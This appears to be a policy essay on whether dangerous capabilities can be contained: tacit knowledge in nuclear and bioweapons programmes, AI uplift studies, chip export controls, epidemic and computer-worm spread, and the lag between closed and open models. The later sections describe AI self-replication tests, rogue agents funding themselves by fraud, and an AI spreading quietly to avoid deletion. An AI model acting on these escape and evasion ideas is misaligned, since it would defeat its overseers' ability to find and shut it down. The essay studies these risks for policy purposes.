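The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes how the first bomb's physicists expected the design to be easy once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too simple. But the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. The Soviet Union later had Fuchs's detailed description of the bomb, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, yet it took four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

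The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. The early failures of the Livermore laboratory are stronger evidence. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that when the United States opened this second weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still fizzled, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But the designers were also trying unusual materials and methods, so they might have done better if they had copied an existing bomb.

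The Nth Country Experiment, in which two inexperienced physicists designed a plausible bomb from public sources, suggests that weapon designers' skill matters less, although the physicists never had to make any of the parts. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. Losing the designers' skill would therefore do more to prevent a modern arsenal than a single crude bomb, which is all a terrorist would need.

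Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but makes it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The history does not seem to support a stronger conclusion. He says that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

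The protection can also wear off without anyone leaking a secret, because manufacturers learn to build skill into equipment. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes the idea of uninvention further, arguing that lasting disarmament means dismantling the whole system that produces the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions. This is probably the only way a government could deliberately let tacit knowledge die out, since it can't make its designers forget what they know but can stop paying people to learn it.

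### Why bioweapons programmes failed

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argues that skill has been a greater obstacle to making them than access to technology. That obstacle matters because germs need no rare metal or enormous plant, which should make them harder to control than nuclear bombs. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that received extensive written protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon. Its staff couldn't produce the weapon until some of the scientists who had designed it came to work beside them. Achieving production took five years, including three spent adapting the process to local equipment and conditions.

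She adds that some of this knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and tends to disappear when the team splits up. This is a particular problem for anyone working in secret. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge inside a programme, and that small programmes face much the same obstacles as large ones.

One of her examples is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists. It tried for years to make biological weapons but is not known to have killed anyone with them. In 1995 it killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent, a chemical weapon. The difficulty of making one kind of weapon gives limited protection if the same group can switch to another.

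The historical evidence has weaknesses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, according to an Arms Control Association review of her book, and such experts may overestimate how much a project depended on them. She rightly criticises assessments that consider only how someone might obtain a germ and ignore the work of turning it into a weapon, but that argument is strongest for a disease like anthrax, which doesn't normally pass from person to person. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so an attacker might need fewer of the skills that past programmes lacked.

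Her remedies include export controls and inspections. Export controls help partly by making a lack of skill a bigger obstacle. A secret programme that can't buy the equipment it wants has to combine poorly matched equipment from several suppliers, and it may lack the expertise to make it work. Inspections can help even when they find nothing, because people who expect inspectors may stop work, move their equipment or destroy part of their stock.

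### Does AI advice replace practice?

An AI model might supply some of the missing expertise. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). This result didn't show whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked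 without human guidance in a real laboratory, on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.759). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. In an additional analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent range 0.74 to 2.62).

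AI models in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so any comparison between the groups is imprecise, and a determined person could keep trying for longer than eight weeks. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the course of the trial, the people with AI came to rate its help lower, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

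AI made a much bigger difference when the work took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The models often did even better by themselves, so the novices were apparently not using them as well as they could have.

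A later analysis of the laboratory trial suggests that AI's ability to help people think, but not to teach them manual skills, only partly explains the results. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so a lack of practical skill appeared to be the main obstacle.

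*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks. Many participants had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21. The AI models had often given bad advice, but 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

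If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at practical work. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as a measure of what current models can do, which would take another trial to settle.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that beginners can't recognise bad advice, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone laboratory skill. Better models weaken only the first objection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because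 someone who wants to cause harm may not need the harder skills.

The two sides mostly disagree about which skills a real attack would require. Neither can argue the point fully in public without publishing details that might help an attacker.

Physical work slows professional scientists too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. For now, practical work remains a bottleneck in biology. But the protection this provides is uncertain and probably shrinking, which strengthens the case for controlling physical materials, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

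### Who makes the chips

Automating PCR reduced the skill needed to do it. A finished AI model goes much further, because the person who runs it needs almost none of the skill that went into making it. Training and running a model both require chips, which are the main physical bottleneck for AI.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply most of the fast memory the chips need. Barnett notes that new ways of manufacturing chips have historically taken decades to mature, so this concentration may last for some time. The concentration also makes new chips much easier to track than chips already sold.

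Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, liken AI chips to the ingredients of nuclear weapons because a bomb and an advanced model both require scarce physical inputs. But a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and inspectors can check that it has not done so. AI chips have no such dividing line, because the same chip, and often the same model, can help to design a medicine or a poison.

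The data centres where companies train frontier models are large and distinctive. One with 100,000 leading chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, doubts that arms control will work well for AI because computers lack "large, distinctive physical footprints", but his objection applies to office computers rather than these data centres. Barnett suggests that satellite images, electricity records and delivery paperwork could help reveal undeclared sites without intrusive inspections.

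### Export controls and smuggling

In October 2022 the US government barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China without a licence. The rules limited both a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips to China legally until the government tightened the rules a year later.

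The United States has since relaxed part of the policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. Nvidia still could not sell its newest designs to China.

Many chips had reached China illegally in the meantime. Grunewald and Fist estimated in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4 per cent of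 the central estimate for 2024 alone.

Whether leaks on this scale matter depends on what the controls are for. A few thousand chips scattered among many buyers do little to help anyone train a frontier model, but 140,000 held by one developer might be enough. Barnett (2026) still counts smuggling and legal sales among the trends that could make AI development impossible to restrain. He says most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

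Export controls also give China a strong reason to develop its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the supply chain will become less concentrated and the controls much less effective. Selling chips to China may weaken that incentive, but it puts more of them where American inspectors can't check them. Barnett would therefore restrict manufacturing equipment in particular. He would also require new chips to work only if they confirm their location, because a tracker that the owner can turn off is weak evidence of where a chip is.

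### Training a model and running one

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. During training, the chips constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to keep them together and link them with very fast connections. To run the model, a computer mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights and enough processing power to answer at a useful speed.

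The weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them can hold such a model with a little room to spare. Compression can make the model smaller still.

Chip controls can still limit how much people do with a model they already have. A cluster of 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies of this model, while someone with one server could run only one, although a single copy can serve several users at once. The limit matters more for newer models that do better when they spend longer on a problem. Barnett notes that if a dangerous task took a very large amount of such reasoning, people might be able to do it only on big clusters that governments already monitor. But a terrorist who wants a few days of good advice would need far less.

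Developers may also learn to spread training over many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the heavy data traffic such training might produce, though he concedes that skilled developers could hide it. Lowering the permitted size of a cluster would help, but it would also subject more people to inspection.

### How quickly a threshold wears away

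Better algorithms gradually undermine the limit on training in Barnett's regime. He cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, it takes log *F* ÷ log *r* years to fall by a factor *F*. A 1,000-fold fall takes about 6.3 years at 3-fold a year (3 ÷ 0.477) and about 1.7 years at 60-fold a year (3 ÷ 1.778).

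A table shows what this would mean for a capability that takes 100,000 chips to train at the start:

| Chips needed later | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 8 | 8.6 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |

These figures assume that progress continues at a steady rate, that it helps small training runs as much as large ones, and that neither the chips nor the length of training changes. Some of these assumptions make the limit seem to last longer than it would. If chips also became 40 per cent faster every year, the 6.3 years would fall to 4.8. A developer could also train on a tenth of the chips for ten times as long.

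Other assumptions make the limit look weaker than it is. Researchers may run out of easy improvements, and some of the best so far have helped large training runs much more than small ones. A ban on certain research might slow progress further, if governments could enforce it.

The estimates differ so much partly because researchers measure different things. At the low end, Ho and colleagues (2024) studied how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a 3-fold fall each year. The 60-fold figure comes from Scher's 2025 work on how little computation later models need to match earlier ones on tests of ability. That comparison also includes gains from better training data, extra training after the main stage, and distillation from stronger models. It may also exaggerate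 progress, because a small model can match a larger one on a test without being as capable.

The difference matters for policy because distillation requires a stronger model. If one company has already trained a dangerous model and governments want to keep others from catching up, the faster rates may be the better guide. If no one has trained such a model, developers can't copy its answers, and the requirement may fall more slowly. This supports Barnett's view that governments should act before training. Anyone who secretly broke the limit could also speed up everyone else.

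### Years of control, or control that fails when it matters

People who favour containment can accept all of this and still want to control chips. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the controls to keep terrorists and small hostile states from building or running powerful models, and Barnett would use them to keep an international halt possible. For either purpose, a limit that lasted six years could be very valuable. Governments could also lower the threshold as algorithms improved, but Barnett says that controlling computation would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

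Toner replies that people who want to misuse AI can wait for the cost to fall. Chip controls work best while only a few rich companies could build the model anyway, and they weaken as criminals and terrorists become able to afford it. Klyman and Piliero think that chip restrictions can limit who builds the most advanced models, but that preventing the spread or misuse of a finished model is nearly impossible. They would put more effort into agreements about behaviour, like the Cold War agreement that kept American and Soviet warships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other without limiting the ships themselves. Such agreements can restrain governments but not terrorists, who don't sign them.

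The case for chip controls is therefore much stronger for preventing the training of a new frontier model than the misuse of an existing one. Even for training, the burden of monitoring grows quickly. Suppose governments monitor every cluster of 1,000 chips or more, and the number of chips needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, they would have to monitor clusters of about 111 chips after two years and 12 after four. By then they would be inspecting universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

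## Whether something that copies itself can be held inside a boundary

Smugglers who get 5,000 AI chips into a country have only 5,000 chips there. But a single germ, computer worm or self-copying AI system that escapes can multiply into millions, so one failure to contain it can undo all the earlier successes.

The risk of an escape adds up the same way the risk of a leaked secret does. If 50 laboratories keep a dangerous virus, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting it out in a year, the chance of at least one escape within 20 years is 63 per cent. How much an escape matters depends on how the virus spreads.

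### How an escape can die out

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. An outbreak shrinks if R is below 1 and can grow if R is above 1. R₀ is the value at the start, before anyone is immune or taking precautions.

An outbreak with R above 1 can still die out by luck, because the first few people infected may happen not to pass the disease on. Suppose R is 3, and an infected person's next event is either infecting someone else or ceasing to be infectious, always with the same odds. To average three infections per person, the next event must be an infection three times out of four. (The number of people each case infects then follows what statisticians call a geometric distribution.) Let *q* be the probability that a chain of infections started by one person dies out. Either that person stops being infectious first,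 or they infect someone and there are now two chains, both of which have to die out:

*q* = 1/4 + (3/4)*q*²

The solutions are 1 and 1/3, and the smaller one is the correct probability. The same reasoning gives 1/R for any R above 1.

One introduction of this disease therefore dies out by itself a third of the time. The chance that five separate introductions all die out is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4 per cent, so something that keeps escaping will almost certainly spread eventually.

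Real diseases often spread less evenly than this. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, most patients infected nobody and a few infected dozens. James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2005 how uneven the spread was. With their estimate and the same R of 3, one introduction dies out about 76 per cent of the time, and five introductions all die out about a quarter of the time. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, warn that an outbreak that fades out by chance is fundamentally different from one that somebody has brought under control. A laboratory that has had three harmless leaks may therefore just have been lucky.

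If precautions keep R, the average number of new cases each case causes, below 1, each escape leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting the first. That is two cases if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. A boundary can therefore leak repeatedly and still work, as long as whatever gets out can't sustain itself and a handful of cases is tolerable.

### Isolation and invisible spread

The oldest way to reduce R is to isolate people who are visibly ill. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004), Fraser, Riley and colleagues worked out when this can succeed. They used R₀ and θ (theta), the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or without any symptoms.

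If health workers perfectly isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear, they prevent only the transmission that would have happened afterward. The reproduction number falls from R₀ to R₀ × θ, where θ is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms. Isolation alone can therefore stop an outbreak only if θ is less than 1/R₀, which means the average patient infects fewer than one person before looking ill.

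Fraser and colleagues estimated both numbers for four viruses. Multiplying them shows what perfect isolation would leave:

| Virus | R₀ | θ | R after perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Under 11% | Under 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30 to 50% | Up to 10.5 |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Above 80% | 0.8 to 5 |

HIV spreads less easily than smallpox but is much harder to stop by isolation, because people can carry it for years before they get sick. Isolation alone might not be enough to control smallpox, but Fraser and colleagues calculated that combining it with effective tracing and quarantine of patients' contacts would control an outbreak even at the highest plausible R₀.

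The upper limit for influenza comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and pandemic flu spreads much less readily in the wider population. Its speed is still a problem. If R₀ were only 2 and each person infected others after three days on average, cases would double about every two days. Officials who took ten days to respond would face roughly thirty times as many cases as at the start.

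Isolation is never perfect, and small lapses can matter a lot. If θ is the share of transmission that happens before or without symptoms, and isolation prevents a fraction ε of the rest, R becomes R₀(1 − ε + εθ). For SARS with an R₀ of 4 and a θ of 11 per cent, perfect isolation gives an R of 0.44 and 90 per cent isolation gives 0.80. At 75 per cent, R is 1.33 and the epidemic grows.

### Why SARS stopped and COVID-19 did not

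SARS appeared in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002 and reached Hong Kong by the following February. It then spread to 32 other countries or regions, infected about 8,459 people and killed more than 800 (Abdullah, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2003, *Lessons from the Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Outbreak in Hong Kong*). There was no vaccine or proven treatment, but by July 2003 health authorities had stopped the outbreak, mostly by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts.

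The virus was much easier to contain because the amount in a patient's body peaked five to ten days after the illness began, which gave hospitals time to isolate people before they became most infectious. In Hong Kong, patients at first waited too long to go to hospital, but the delay shortened as officials urged them to report early.

The margin may have been narrower than Fraser and colleagues suggest. *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS*, another 2004 analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the measurements and found that R stayed above 1 in a quarter of its estimates even with perfect isolation. It recommended combining several measures, such as faster diagnosis and fewer contacts, which is roughly what the affected cities did.

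The virus that causes COVID-19 is a close relative of the SARS virus, and early estimates of its R₀ were similar, at around 2.5. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out that if the share of transmission that happens without symptoms is above 1/R₀, isolating people with clear symptoms can't control an outbreak unless something else, such as immunity, also slows it. For an R₀ of 2.5, that threshold is 40 per cent. Xi He and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 44 per cent of transmission happened before symptoms began, and some infected people never developed any. Thompson and colleagues consider transmission without symptoms a key reason why COVID-19 is still circulating and SARS is not.

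Contact tracing helps, but it has to reach people before they pass the virus on. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review of early research, describes a model of outbreaks with an R₀ above 2.5, in which tracing and isolation succeeded when less than 1 per cent of transmission occurred before symptoms appeared.

Australia, New Zealand and China still eliminated COVID-19 within their borders for long periods, even though people without symptoms could spread it. They closed their borders, tested people who felt well and, when necessary, ordered everyone to stay at home. Testing in effect lowers θ, because it identifies infected people before they have symptoms. But a government has to restrict more people to stop a disease when its spread is harder to see. These measures affected millions of healthy people, whereas the response to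 SARS had mostly affected the sick and those who had been near them.

### Escapes from laboratories

The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977. Less than a year later, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught the disease in Birmingham, England, where she worked one floor above a university smallpox laboratory. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, though investigators never established for certain how it reached her. Parker died in September 1978. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived. Health officials traced and quarantined hundreds of contacts, and nobody else caught the disease.

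It was not the first such accident. In 1973 a technician at a London laboratory caught smallpox and spent several days on an ordinary hospital ward before doctors recognised the disease. Two people visiting the patient in the next bed became infected and died. After the Birmingham accident, other countries destroyed their stocks or handed them over, until only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia officially held the virus. This was probably the most effective precaution available, because it reduced the number of laboratories from which the virus could escape.

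SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within a year of the epidemic's end. The researchers infected in Singapore and Taipei did not infect anyone else. The Beijing escape led to nine cases, including the laboratory workers, and one worker's mother died before officials stopped the outbreak.

In 1977, a strain of H1N1 flu appeared in China and the Soviet Union and soon spread around the world. Flu viruses normally change every year, but this one was almost identical to strains from about 1950. Most scientists who have studied it think it came from a frozen sample, through either a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. Its descendants circulated until 2009, when a new pandemic strain displaced them.

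These escapes turned out much as one would predict from Fraser and colleagues' figures. Officials limited smallpox and SARS to a few cases but had no realistic chance of containing flu. The outcome depended more on which pathogen escaped than on the laboratory's precautions. A mirror bacterium would be especially worrying because predators and immune systems might do little to reduce its R.

### Cohen's computer viruses

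In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, tested a program that inserted copies of itself into other programs. Whenever someone ran an infected program, it could infect whatever that person had permission to change. Cohen ran five tests on a shared university computer, with the administrators' consent. He gained complete control of the computer within an hour each time, and once in less than five minutes. The administrators then refused to allow further experiments.

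Cohen's paper *Computer Viruses* (1984) explains that ordinary security had not helped because the virus never broke a rule. If Alice can run Bob's programs and Bob can run Carol's, a virus that starts with Carol can reach Alice, even if Alice and Carol have never shared anything directly. In general, an infection can reach everyone connected to its origin by a chain of sharing.

Rules designed to protect secrets can help a virus reach the most sensitive machines. Military systems typically let a general read what a private has written but not the reverse, so a virus written by a private could spread up to the general. If the system also stopped the general from reading what the private wrote, to keep out untrustworthy material, the two would be unable to share anything.

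Cohen also proved, with an argument similar to the halting problem proof, that no program can identify every virus without error. Someone could always write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector labels it harmless. Cohen concluded that only isolation can completely prevent infection, and most people would not accept isolation because they use computers to share things.

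Even an isolated system can be infected through the devices people are allowed to connect to it. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, but the Stuxnet worm reached them around 2009, probably on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. It also spread to tens of thousands of other computers around the world.

Cohen's theorem matters less for an epidemic than for a single machine. Antivirus software that misses some infections can still end an outbreak if it removes the virus quickly enough that each infected computer infects, on average, fewer than one other. Patching works like vaccination, and the share of computers that need it is 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the average number of others each infected computer would infect if none were patched. If R₀ is 3, two-thirds of computers need the patch. If it is 20, 95 per cent do, which is difficult to achieve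 because many owners never install updates.

### How Conficker survived

The worm Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. It infected millions of computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

Each infected computer checked 250 internet addresses a day for new instructions. Researchers worked out which addresses the worm would check and registered them first, so that its creators couldn't use them. The creators responded in early 2009 with a version that could choose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than a hundred countries' domains. A group of companies and researchers then persuaded internet registries around the world to block the addresses in advance.

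The defenders mostly kept Conficker's creators from using the computers they had infected, and the creators eventually stopped releasing new versions. But hundreds of thousands of machines still carried the worm about ten years later. Whether the defense succeeded depends on its goal, since it made the worm nearly useless without eliminating it.

Whenever defenders blocked Conficker, people had to write a new version, and those people could lose interest or go to prison. An AI system that spread in the same way might be able to write its own new versions.

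### What an AI system would need

Researchers call it "autonomous replication" when an AI model sets up and runs copies of itself without human help. To keep replicating, a model would have to obtain its own weights, computers to run them on, and probably money to pay for those computers. It would also have to install itself on them and stay running when people tried to remove it. Its reproduction number would be the average number of new copies each copy set up before somebody shut it down.

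The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to copy itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model they tested had a better than 50% chance of completing a task at least once in ten attempts. Counting only the hardest version of each task, it did so in nine groups.

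The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks progress on 11 of 20 groups of tests that measure the skills a model would need to copy itself. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and the Institute thought that models would probably fail in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. It had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

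A model that succeeds at 60 per cent of separate tasks would complete a full replication less often, but repeated attempts could make at least one success likely. If replication had four stages and the model passed each one 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. With ten independent attempts, it would have a 75 per cent chance of completing them all at least once. The four equal stages are hypothetical, and the Institute did not measure them. The risk depends heavily on whether a failed attempt would be detected, because detection could prevent further attempts.

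Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* describes more recent tests of the later stages, in which Palisade Research's agents broke into other computers and copied themselves there. The success rate of the best models rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. The researchers had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable and told the agents to replicate, so the tests show what models can do against weak defences when told to, but not whether they would try to without being told.

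While these scores rose, AI companies paid less attention to the risk in their safety policies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies listed autonomous replication as a capability that would require safeguards. Live in the Future reports that Anthropic has since dropped replication from the capabilities that trigger its strictest protections, and that OpenAI now treats it as a subject for research.

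### Fifteen television boxes

In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months from being able to spread across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Most people who worried about replication had assumed that an escaped model would need data-centre chips, and the paper questions that assumption.

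*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 26 billion weights ran across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about one word every three or four seconds.

Zhou and Freeman also tested how well models could install AI on unfamiliar equipment. A model with 9 billion weights succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. In a simplified test of the whole process, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could already complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They calculated that these smaller models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they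 kept improving at their past rate.

The experiment was easier than real conditions in several ways. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security steps. Saxton quotes them calling the results an upper bound and conceding, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes a stronger objection from critics, that nothing had copied itself. GLM-5.2, the model in charge, was running elsewhere and installing a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on the devices. I think the critics are right that "self-replicating" is the wrong word, because the smaller model may be unable to install further models itself. But the objection will no longer apply if small models become as good at the task as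 GLM-5.2, and the forecast that they will is the part of the work most worth checking.

The household version would also be weak and slow. 量子位 cites the researchers' estimate that 2 million hijacked devices, about as many as one criminal network controlled at its peak, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Their combined computing power would equal about 40 top AI chips, while developers train frontier models on tens of thousands. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over days. At three days per doubling, one infected device would become 2 million in about nine weeks. If defenders noticed the spread, they would have far more time to respond than they had against the Slammer worm of 2003, which at first doubled every 8.5 seconds.

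### Whether anyone could stop it

A frontier model would spread much less easily than a small one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that a rogue frontier system would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, and then might need specialised hardware to run them. A server with eight leading chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and its owner would probably notice a stranger using it. Cloud companies can check customers' identities and close accounts. Governments and companies could gradually shut rogue copies out of most of the world's chip supply, and the copies would then fall further behind each year as better chips went only to known buyers.

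In 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents multiplying on a large scale, perhaps until they did as much work as millions of people. METR thought the agents could earn money through fraud and obtain computers without posing as a legitimate business.

Both positions may be right about different models. Keeping track of chips could restrain a model that needs a large server, but not one that runs on a television box. Algorithms also keep improving, so capabilities that need a server today will need less hardware later. If the weights are already public, neither a criminal nor the model has to steal them. Someone who wanted to start an AI worm could release it repeatedly until one release took hold, so defenders could not count on every release dying out.

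The other large disagreement is about adaptation. Germs adapt too, and Thompson and colleagues warn that a germ that is easy to control at first may evolve to spread faster. But evolution works by chance and takes many generations. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, according to 量子位, success rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent when each generation of the AI could leave notes for the next. If a worm's R rose in the same proportion, from 0.9 to about 1.7, the worm would stop dying out and start to spread.

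A capable AI might also be able to choose how visible it was. The share of a virus's spread that happens unseen is set by biology, so doctors can measure it and plan around it. An AI that expected people to delete any copy they found would have a reason to spread quietly, even if that slowed it down, which would make it more like HIV than SARS. People don't always notice even unconcealed activity quickly, as OpenAI's slow response to the July 2026 breakout showed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also got into real systems, during tests that were wrongly connected to the internet.

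Defenders can adapt as well, and they would usually have better tools. A small model running on stolen television boxes would face security companies using frontier models on thousands of chips. This is a good reason to expect that people could suppress the first AI worms, at least on maintained computers. It is a much weaker reason if the escaped system is the most capable model in existence, because defenders would then have no better model to use against it.

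Cheap household devices will probably be the hardest place to get R below 1. Many never receive security updates, and their owners may not think of them as computers. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm running on them would have no central point that anyone could switch off. Defenders could tolerate the remnants of Conficker because the worm had not changed since 2009. Surviving copies of an AI worm might improve by replacing their weights with those of each better small model that a developer published.

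## How long restricted AI capabilities stay restricted, and what the delay buys

The release lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its appearance in an open-weight one. It is roughly how long criminals and hospitals that want a better model have to wait for a developer to publish one. A company that withholds a model can't keep its capabilities scarce for much longer than that, and Toner's adaptation buffer depends on the same delay.

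### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months. The gap in scores was about 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the comparison in May and found that the gap had averaged four months and 8 points since January.

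These averages are less precise than they look. In the data behind the May estimate, Epoch AI gives a score of 151.6 to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scored 150. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model released three days later. Comparing a single pair of models can therefore give almost any lag from zero to eight months.

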